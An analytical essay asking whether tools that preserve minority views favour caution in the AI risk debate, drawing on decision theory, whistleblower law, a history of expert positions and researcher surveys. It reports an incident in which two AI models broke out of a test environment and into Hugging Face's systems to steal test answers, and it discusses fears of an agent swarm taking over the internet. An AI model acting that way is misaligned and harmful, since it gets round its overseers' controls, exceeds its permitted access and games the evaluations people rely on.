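# Whether dissent-preserving tools favor caution or protect both sides of the AI risk debate

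## What it means for a dissent-preserving tool to be neutral

When a group makes a decision, it usually produces one answer, such as a vote, an agreed text or a recommendation, and the views that lost tend to disappear. A dissent-preserving tool is a procedure or software system that records, displays or gives weight to minority views instead of reporting only what most participants accept. In the debate over catastrophic risk from AI, people often recommend such tools because a lone warning might otherwise get lost. But the same design can also preserve the objections of someone who thinks the warning is wrong and the precautions are a mistake. Although the tools can serve both people, it isn't obvious that they are neutral between them.

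Four kinds come up repeatedly:

- A minority report is a statement, alongside a committee's main findings, in which the members who disagreed give their reasons.
- An opinion map groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and displays the resulting camps. The makers of Polis, a platform of this kind, recommend it for gathering feedback while "retaining minority opinions".
- An AI-written group statement with attached objections is a summary that a language model drafts from everyone's contributions. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes that every draft carry at least one minority critique and a "tension" line naming the value conflicts that remain.
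- A protected reporting channel lets insiders raise a concern without losing their jobs. One example is the portal, which *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes, where the state's attorney general takes anonymous complaints.

A tool can record a view without giving it any weight. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) includes a case in which a panel of AI agents had to determine whether the ventricles in a medical scan were enlarged. The coordinating agent noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise mattered, but it chose the wrong answer because two of the three agents backed it, even though the correct view was on record. A tool can also display some views more prominently than others. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, objects that Polis highlights statements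 with support across groups, which makes the more divisive ones less visible.

### The hope and the worry

Dissent-preserving tools are meant to help early warnings survive the pressure to agree. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that employees of AI companies see the risks first and cannot speak freely. Its leading example is Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Ordinary whistleblower law was little use to them because it covers reports of lawbreaking, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

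According to Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors" by powerful people who do not want a takeover but underestimate how likely it is. If that is right, anything that keeps an unwelcome estimate in front of them is very valuable.

The worry is that the tool preserves dissent without checking whether the dissenter is right. If a group correctly concludes that a system is dangerous, the tool still keeps the objection to that conclusion in circulation, perhaps with a right of reply.

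Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that the existence of dissent alone reveals little. In their model, each adviser answers a yes-or-no question independently and is right with the same probability. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is correct more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers disagree with it in about 61% of cases. The formula for the chance of such a split stays the same if the probabilities of being right and wrong are swapped, so they call it "side-blind". Disagreement is normal in a panel that is working well, so a tool that makes it visible will show a lot of mistaken dissent along with the valuable kind.

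Forethought also observes that people may be more eager to invest in strong new methods of reasoning while they expect those methods to support what they already believe, and may turn against them if they learn otherwise. Enthusiasm for dissent-preserving tools among people worried about AI is therefore weak evidence that the tools would help those people, and no evidence that the tools would help only them.

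### The two sides, and some disputes that do not fit

In a given decision, the cautious side wants to slow, restrict or check an activity because it might cause harm, and the anti-caution side opposes the restriction. Neither term implies praise or blame, because caution can be foolish and opposing a precaution can be prudent. The labels describe a person's position on a single decision, so an engineer who wants to hold back a particular model might still oppose a licensing law.

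People oppose caution for different reasons. Some think the predicted harm is unlikely or exaggerated, and better tests might change their minds. Others accept the risk but doubt the remedy. SB 1047, an AI safety bill, had drawn criticism for heavy-handed mandates before California's governor vetoed it, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Someone could make that criticism and still agree with everything the bill's backers said about the danger. Still others may think the danger is real and the restriction effective, but object that patients or businesses would wait too long for something useful. A tool that stores only votes lumps all these people together, while one that stores reasons at least lets a later reader find out which objection the evidence has since answered.

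Some disputes do not divide neatly into caution and anti-caution. Critics who want attention on present harms, such as discrimination or fraud, may favor strict rules today but oppose a measure aimed at catastrophe because it draws effort away from those harms. Other people think that slowing one country's developers would hand the lead to less careful ones and so raise the total risk. The definitions above put them on the anti-caution side of a vote on slowing down, even though they oppose it only because they fear catastrophe. A tool with only these two categories will misclassify both groups, so a count of how often "caution" won would partly reflect how someone sorted the arguments.

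### Neutral rule and neutral effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting method as neutral if exchanging two candidates on every ballot also exchanges them in the outcome, and as anonymous if the outcome stays the same when two voters swap ballots. In this sense, a rule for preserving dissent is neutral if it treats two minorities of equal size and evidence alike, even when their positions are swapped.

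Part of Zaghouani's proposal passes this test. Participants may challenge any clause that misrepresents them, with a baseline of three challenges per round, and people from small opinion clusters get extra challenges regardless of what the cluster believes. Under the illustrative formula, someone whose cluster makes up a tenth of the group gets 4.8 challenges and someone in the other nine tenths gets 3.2 (presumably with some rounding).

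A tool that gives a minority power over the result is harder to make neutral. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that is neutral, anonymous, respectful of unanimous preferences and responsive to added support. A procedure that lets one person in ten prevail must therefore give up at least one of those properties. It usually gives up neutrality, by giving the power only to those who favor one option (anyone may stop a release, but nobody may force one), or anonymity, by giving the power to one office-holder. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* discusses the same theorem as an argument against supermajority requirements, which treat all voters alike but not both outcomes. The theorem does not constrain a tool that only records or displays dissent, which can be perfectly neutral as a procedure because it leaves the choice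 to whoever had it before.

Neutral effect is a different property. A tool has it if, in actual use, it changes decisions toward caution as often as away from it. Political philosophers make a similar distinction when they ask whether a state is neutral between its citizens' ideas of the good life. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes neutrality as a limit on the reasons a state may give from "consequential neutrality", which concerns the effects of its policies. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, develops another conception, neutrality of treatment, which requires institutions to accommodate rival ideas of the good life equally. A neutral rule is closest to neutrality of treatment.

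A neutral rule can have an uneven effect. Suppose 100 decisions each have a lone dissenter, and 80 of the dissenters favor caution while 20 oppose it. If a tool lets one dissenter in ten on each side change the result, it moves eight decisions toward caution and two away from it, because more of the dissenters are cautious. An uneven effect is not necessarily a fault. If groups tend to release things too readily, a tool that corrects their errors should push toward caution more often than away from it. Judging the effect therefore requires some idea of which decisions were mistaken, and that is mostly unavailable for rare catastrophes.

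### A minority of what?

Whether a view is a minority view depends on the reference group, the population being counted. For AI, that could be a group such as researchers, company staff, governments or the public, and the same opinion can be rare in one and common in another.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise concerns about one immigrant neighborhood. An automated summary might fold those 200 into a generic category or drop them. The people who wrote them are only 2% of all commenters, but they could easily be most of the commenters from that neighborhood, in which case the summary has hidden the concerns of a local majority.

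Software often determines which groups count as minorities without anyone noticing. Zaghouani defines minority clusters as those below the median size, plus any that participants or facilitators flag as under-represented. Under a definition like that, the number of minorities depends on how the clustering algorithm divides participants. If it puts cautious participants into three small clusters (worried about weapons, about loss of control, about fraud) and leaves their opponents in one large cluster, the cautious side gets several protected minorities even if it outnumbers the opponents overall. Splitting up the opponents instead would give them the advantage.

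### A panel of ten

In a hypothetical case, a ten-person panel at an AI company must decide whether to release a new model. Nine members agree and one dissents. In one version, the nine want to release the model, and the cautious dissenter believes the tests missed a serious danger. In the other, the nine want to withhold it, and the anti-caution dissenter believes that the danger is overstated, that withholding the model won't prevent it, or that delay would do more harm. The two dissenters are equally expert and have equally good evidence.

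Judging by the votes alone, a lone dissenter who warns of a danger and a lone dissenter who sees none deserve the same hearing. In Sasahara and colleagues' model, if the odds start even, a nine-to-one vote moves them to about 26 to 1 in the majority's favor when each member is right 60% of the time, and to about 880 to 1 when each is right 70% of the time. These odds are the same whichever way the nine voted. They assume that members judge independently, which colleagues who read the same test reports do not quite do, and that members are no more likely to miss a danger than to imagine one.

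Two dissenters with equal odds of being right can still affect a decision differently, though. The action threshold is the probability of harm above which a precaution is judged worth taking. Suppose it is 2%. At odds of 26 to 1 against, the cautious dissenter has nearly a 4% chance of being right, so the panel should withhold the model even though nine of its members voted to release it. An anti-caution dissenter with the same chance of being right doesn't change the decision, because the probability of harm is still about 96%. If the threshold is 98%, for a precaution whose downsides are nearly as large as the harm it prevents, only the anti-caution dissenter changes the decision. This difference comes from the stakes of each kind of error, and a tool that handles dissent evenly will not remove it.

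Beyond the stakes, several features of the procedure could make the two versions come out differently.

Neutrality depends partly on who may speak. California's SB 53, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing covered employees for disclosing what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's rules for such developers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law may therefore protect an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous, but not a colleague who thinks the company is needlessly withholding a safe and useful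 one. This one-sided protection may still leave the overall setting more balanced than before, since a company that wants to sell its model has little reason to silence people who are eager to release it. Even cautious dissenters are not all protected. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law covers an unclearly defined subset of employees and leaves out evaluation providers, so an outside tester on the panel could face retaliation.

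A tool's prompts also affect its neutrality. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) suggests a chat bot that asks, before a vote, which risk increases if the group picks option A. If option A is always "release", the bot invites dissent only in favor of caution.

Another feature is how the panel combines views. If it counts votes, each dissenter loses nine to one. It might instead use pooling, which combines several people's probabilities into one number by a formula. Some formulas let a single extreme estimate move the result a long way.

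Neutrality also depends on the default, meaning what happens if the group reaches no decision. Suppose any dissent triggers two more weeks of review, a rule that appears neutral. If the model stays unreleased during the review, a cautious dissenter gets the delay they wanted, while an anti-caution dissenter gets only more discussion. Letting one person or a small group veto a release favors caution in the same way. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, from 2024, gives a board committee authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, and mentions no matching authority to speed one up. But some arrangements allow the default to be overridden. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so an anti-caution dissenter who loses in the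 advisory group could still persuade leadership. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was in preparation.

The burden of proof can favor one side even where nobody has a veto. A rule to release a model unless someone demonstrates a danger puts the burden on the cautious dissenter, while a rule to withhold it until someone demonstrates safety puts the burden on the anti-caution dissenter. Safety is probably harder to demonstrate, because one successful misuse shows that a model can do harm, but no number of failed attempts quite shows that it can't. Philosophers discuss the choice of standard in terms of inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. The worse the consequences of an error, the more evidence one should want before risking it.

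Finally, neutrality depends on who funds the dissent. Weinberg notes that gaps in information between well-resourced and under-resourced participants often distort the outcome of public deliberation. In the company, the lone panelist needs staff time and computing power to run another test, and a firm eager to ship would more likely fund tests that might clear the model than tests that might block its release. Outside the company, the money can come from developers with products to sell or from donors who fear a catastrophe. An open Polis conversation counts the votes of whoever takes part, so a side that can afford enough outreach may no longer look like a minority.

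## How the minority position in the AI risk debate changed sides

In the ten-person panel, the lone dissenter could be on either side. In the real debate over AI risk, the dissenters were for a long time the cautious ones. By late 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies had asked for ways to slow AI development, several of the companies' chief executives had agreed, and the president of the United States had refused. The two sides may therefore appear to have swapped places.

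The minority position has only partly changed sides, because a dissenter can lack numbers, power or both. Dissenters are outnumbered when few members of a reference group share their view, and powerless when they can neither bring about nor block the decision they care about. A lone employee is usually both. A president who rejects the view of most experts is outnumbered among them but can still do as he likes.

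The record of who took which position consists mostly of letters, speeches, resignations and official acts. These sources make it fairly clear who disagreed with whom, but it is hard to tell from them how many others silently agreed with each person.

### The early warnings, 1951–1965

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip humans and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people might be unable to intervene in a fast machine once it was running, so they should be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. A few months later, *Science* printed a rebuttal by Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had taught a computer to play checkers. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out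 what people put into it. The journal worked fairly well as a dissent-preserving tool because it put both arguments on record and left readers to choose between them.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, is harder to assign to a side. In 1965 he described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design successively better machines. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good opened the same article by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early, which would have put him on the anti-caution side of any vote to slow down, though people often quote his condition about docility as a warning. James Barrat reports in his book *Our Final Invention* that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

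A dissent-preserving tool would have protected the cautious side among researchers, because few of them worked on AI risk. Outside research, it would have had no effect, because no company or government was deciding how fast to develop AI.

### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the field's main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Their interim report described overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. Some members wanted more work on what an intelligence explosion would involve, but the report does not give their names or number.

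A minority report would have helped those members. The panelists also suggested explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, so they presumably thought people outside the field were more worried than people inside it. If so, the skeptics, who were a comfortable majority at Asilomar, may have been a minority everywhere else.

### A book and a mild letter, 2014–2015

*Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the worry much harder to dismiss. He argued that a machine far smarter than humans could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference, so people would have to work out how to control it before they built it.

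In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands signed, including Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, also signed, and later became perhaps the best-known critic of the case for catastrophic risk. People who would later disagree about that risk could all sign because the letter didn't commit anyone to stop anything. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, was more skeptical and compared the fear of evil machines to a fear of overpopulation on Mars.

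The cautious side was probably still outnumbered among researchers, but a few of its members now ran laboratories or had a great deal of money. Musk gave $10 million for safety research and helped found OpenAI at the end of the year. At this stage, the cautious side had begun to hold more power than its small numbers would usually bring.

### Two statements and three kinds of reply, 2023

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, which called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people eventually signed, including Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading laboratory paused.

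Two months later, those three did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not call for a pause or any other specific measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore agreed with the pause camp about the danger but not about the remedy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still maintains that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to show how dangerous models would behave, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time.

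The critics objected for different reasons. LeCun called the idea of AI taking over the world "preposterously ridiculous". He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both signed the extinction statement, so he was the only dissenter among the three. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that sincere believers in AI risk were providing cover for companies that wanted regulation to shut out competitors. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two co-authors on an earlier critique of language models objected that the pause letter drew attention away from exploited workers and biased systems and toward hypothetical dangers. But they wanted binding rules on transparency, so a tool that grouped them with Andreessen would have badly misrepresented their position.

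In government, caution had official backing for the first time. In October President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and in November 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm. An official in those governments who thought the concern was overblown might have needed a dissent-preserving tool, while in the companies an employee who wanted to pause development might have needed one.

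### California's veto and the federal turn, 2024–2025

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious failures. California's legislature passed it by wide margins in August 2024. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun and Ng opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had all objected to the bill. These employees were openly contradicting their companies on a law, whereas the 13 signatories of June's "right to warn" letter had asked only to be able to speak.

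Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky ways, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Unlike a veto over a model's release, this veto worked against caution, because the default was to have no law. Newsom alone blocked a bill that most of the legislature supported, and he did so without any tool for protecting minorities.

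The federal government changed direction in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. At a summit in Paris in February, Vice President J. D. Vance told other leaders that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. About 60 countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The US was outnumbered, but most of the leading developers were based there, so its position on safety rules mattered more than that of most signatories.

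The shift was less complete outside the executive branch. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in September Newsom signed SB 53, the narrower law that protects some company whistleblowers. In October the Future of Life Institute published another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it was safe. Hinton and Bengio also signed this statement, but the chief executives who had signed the 2023 extinction statement did not.

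### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and its page later listed 1,171.

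Their one request was that the US government support international work on the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. They argued that AI might soon do most AI research, that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

The signatories did not ask anyone to pause or slow down at the time, and they set no date or danger level at which slowing should begin. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), "They don't want a pause." An engineer who wanted to go at full speed for another year could sign without contradiction. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of how many insiders want the option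 of slowing down, but very weak evidence of how many want to use it.

The signatories were also more senior than those in 2024. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement, so signing was hardly dissent for their staff. Employees who disagreed with pacing now had to contradict their bosses or say nothing, while signing was an easy way to show even partial agreement.

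That makes it hard to use the list to count how many people agree with the statement. Signatories select themselves, and the four main companies employ far more people than signed, although only some of those employees work on the most advanced models. The list also doesn't record people who saw the statement and declined to sign.

### A resignation in September

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He argued that their safety work could not keep up with the competitive pressure, that researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Stanciuc (2026) points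 out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse the companies of faking their safety work.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two days after the resignation, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

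Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, so a tool for keeping lone warnings from getting lost had little to add. The same report mentions two current Anthropic employees who responded in agreement, which shows that some people could say such things and keep their jobs, at least at that company and in that week. It doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed. The posts' reach doesn't show that either, because a dramatic resignation draws far more attention than a researcher who stays at work because he thinks the danger is manageable.

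### A call to slow down, and the refusals

Amodei's position had been shifting for months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported that in January he published a long essay on the dangers of AI while distancing himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024. In June he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, according to Leath's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). On September 12 he argued in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly.

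Amodei's two reasons are that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm of AI agents would try to do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each company, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Training would continue throughout, and he stresses that he is not proposing a halt.

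The next day Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said there could be guardrails, but that the US was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports a more pointed reply from David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council. Sacks wrote that the people asking for a slowdown were the ones setting the pace, so they could agree not to build superintelligence. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Congress was divided and had passed nothing significant, although the Speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for "some guardrails" and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for action to slow down.

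Only two of the eight technology executives covered in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) opposed pacing, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg argued that each company already had the incentive and ability to train its models safely. Huang thought market forces were enough and said "we don't need any new laws". Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis supported pacing or said Amodei was right. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. His colleague Mustafa Suleyman shared the goal of safety but criticized the way Anthropic humanizes its model, Claude.

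A reporter chose these eight prominent people, and most of them have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and could gain from limits that also bound their rivals. These interests are a reason to discount everyone's testimony somewhat, but they do not show which side is right.

The opponents' reasons also conflict. Trump wanted to win a race, while Zuckerberg and Sacks thought companies could slow down on their own, which the July signatories said competition prevents. If someone found a way to verify that Chinese developers were slowing down too, that would greatly weaken Trump's objection but not Zuckerberg's.

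### The UN panel and Huang's zero

Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* describes a September 21 event in New York where members of the UN's independent scientific panel on AI spoke. Asked about Coxon, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and don't know. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, complained that people had for too long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing much.

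Both objected to a way of talking, and neither opposed a particular precaution, so it would be a mistake to count either as anti-caution because of these remarks. The panel has 40 members, and a few remarks at one event aren't enough to tell what most of them think.

Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, made a more useful distinction between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from that knowledge, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolations. The Hugging Face attack is a known event, while the claim that a stronger swarm might soon take over the internet is an extrapolation. A record of dissent would be easier to use if it attached objections to the extrapolation rather than to the attack, because someone can accept every fact about the attack and still doubt the extrapolation.

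Huang went further than the panelists. *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (陈, 2026) reports that he told CBS the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0% and that scaring people was irresponsible. The claim he was rejecting had become stronger as it was repeated. In Fortune's account, Coxon warned that some AI developers believe the technology *could* threaten human life by the end of the decade. 陈's Chinese article drops "some" and comes closer to saying *will*. A 0% estimate is a fair answer to a confident prediction of doom in 2030, but a much bolder answer to Hubinger, who was talking about a one-in-ten chance over a whole decade. A tool that preserves the exact claim alongside the objection would show how much the two sides actually disagree.

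### From pacing to a pause

The statements continued through the autumn. In late September, Hinton and senior figures from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published a white paper on the intelligence explosion, which Good had named in 1965. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that they asked for ways to pause or slow automated AI research if necessary and called such an explosion far from certain. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the paper and had also signed the July statement, so adding up the names on successive documents would count some people twice.

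On October 5 Coxon testified before the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had risked his equity to speak, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon, appeared with him. According to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), Turner said he had sent Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed while two executives were still evaluating them. Hassabis publicly supported a slowdown in September, but a chief executive's general sympathy for caution evidently doesn't guarantee that a cautious employee can change a particular decision.

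The White House did support some restrictions. Nolan reports that over the summer it had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks under export controls and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. After Trump's refusal, it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) also says that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration was thus on the anti-caution side about a general slowdown but on the cautious side about the release of those particular models.

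Meanwhile, the cautious side split. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, and that he thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume as slowly as the US could without losing. In a group where everyone favors pacing, a dissent-preserving tool might therefore have to protect someone who wants more caution than the majority.

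### Did the sides swap?

The table shows which side a tool that protects outnumbered people would have helped at each stage. The entries for the public since 2023 are based on polls, most of which have leaned toward caution.

| Stage | Research field | Companies | Government | Public | What happened to the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–65 | Cautious | Nothing to decide | Nothing to decide | No good record | No decision |
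| 2009 | Cautious | Nothing to decide | Nothing to decide | Perhaps anti-caution | No decision |
| 2014–15 | Probably cautious | Cautious, with some powerful allies | Little to decide | No good record | No decision |
| 2023 | Unclear from letters | Supporters of a pause | Anti-caution | Anti-caution | No pause, some US reporting rules |
| 2024 | Unclear from letters | Cautious staff | Anti-caution, in California's legislature | Anti-caution | Veto of SB 1047 |
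| 2025 | Unclear from letters | Cautious staff | Cautious, in the US executive | Anti-caution | Federal rules withdrawn |
| 2026 | Unclear from letters | Depends on the company | Cautious, in the US executive | Anti-caution | No general slowdown, some releases delayed |

The change is large among company insiders who speak in public. Thirteen people asked for a right to warn in 2024, and two years later more than 1,100 asked for the means to slow down, with their employers' approval in two cases. But the question also changed. The researchers of 2009 doubted that a loss of control was likely, the signatories of 2023 wanted an immediate pause, and those of July 2026 wanted tools to slow down later. Some of the apparent growth in caution is therefore due to a request that was easier to accept. The letters cannot show that the majority of the research field as a whole changed sides.

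In the US executive branch, the minority position shifted in the opposite direction, from skepticism of AI safety rules under Biden to support for a general slowdown under Trump.

The last column changed least. Whenever the question was whether to slow AI development as a whole, the side that opposed slowing got its way, whether or not it was outnumbered. The side that favored slowing did have some power over individual companies, and Sacks was right that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down their own tomorrow. But they had no power over their competitors, and they thought that slowing alone would mostly hand the lead to somebody less careful.

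In 2009 a worried researcher was both outnumbered and powerless, so it would have made little difference which of the two a tool looked for, but in 2026 it matters a great deal. Zaghouani's proposal, for example, gives extra challenges to members of small opinion clusters. If six of Huamani's eight executives fell into one cluster, the extra challenges would go to the other two, Zuckerberg and Huang, who run Meta and Nvidia and need little help being heard. A channel that protects people from retaliation would do nothing for those two but might do a lot for someone in Turner's position.

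Which employees are both outnumbered and powerless now depends on where they work. At Meta, an engineer who wants a coordinated slowdown disagrees with Zuckerberg, though the company's chief scientist signed the July statement. At Anthropic, an engineer who thinks pacing is a damaging mistake disagrees with the chief executive, several co-founders and the company's official position. That engineer would not have signed anything in July, and news of their resignation over the issue would probably not have reached 100 million people.

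## What surveys say about who is in the minority

Surveys can reach people who sign no letters, such as an engineer who quietly thinks pacing is a mistake, because the surveyors decide whom to ask. Most researchers who receive a questionnaire ignore it, and small changes in wording change the answers considerably. Still, the results are clear enough to show that the cautious side has been outnumbered in some groups and has a large majority in others.

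### AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738) and 2023 (2,778). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. In each survey, respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that beat people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5% in all three years.

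In 2023, 68% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If a precaution is worth taking at a 2% chance of disaster, as in one version of the ten-person panel, those optimists count as cautious. Whether caution is a minority view among researchers therefore depends partly on whether they are classified by their general outlook or by whether the probability they give to disaster is high enough to justify acting.

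The 2023 survey also asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 38% a faster one and 27% the current speed, so no view had a majority. But those who chose the current speed would presumably vote against slowing down, leaving the cautious side outnumbered nearly two to one. Respondents were also told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about handing the lead to a less careful rival. A proposal for one country to slow down alone would probably have had less support.

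Critics concentrated on another question, which asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the respondents said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that this framing encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part, and another critic complained that the surveyors had left out certain conferences. If many people who dislike the questions also decline, the respondents will look more worried than the field as a whole.

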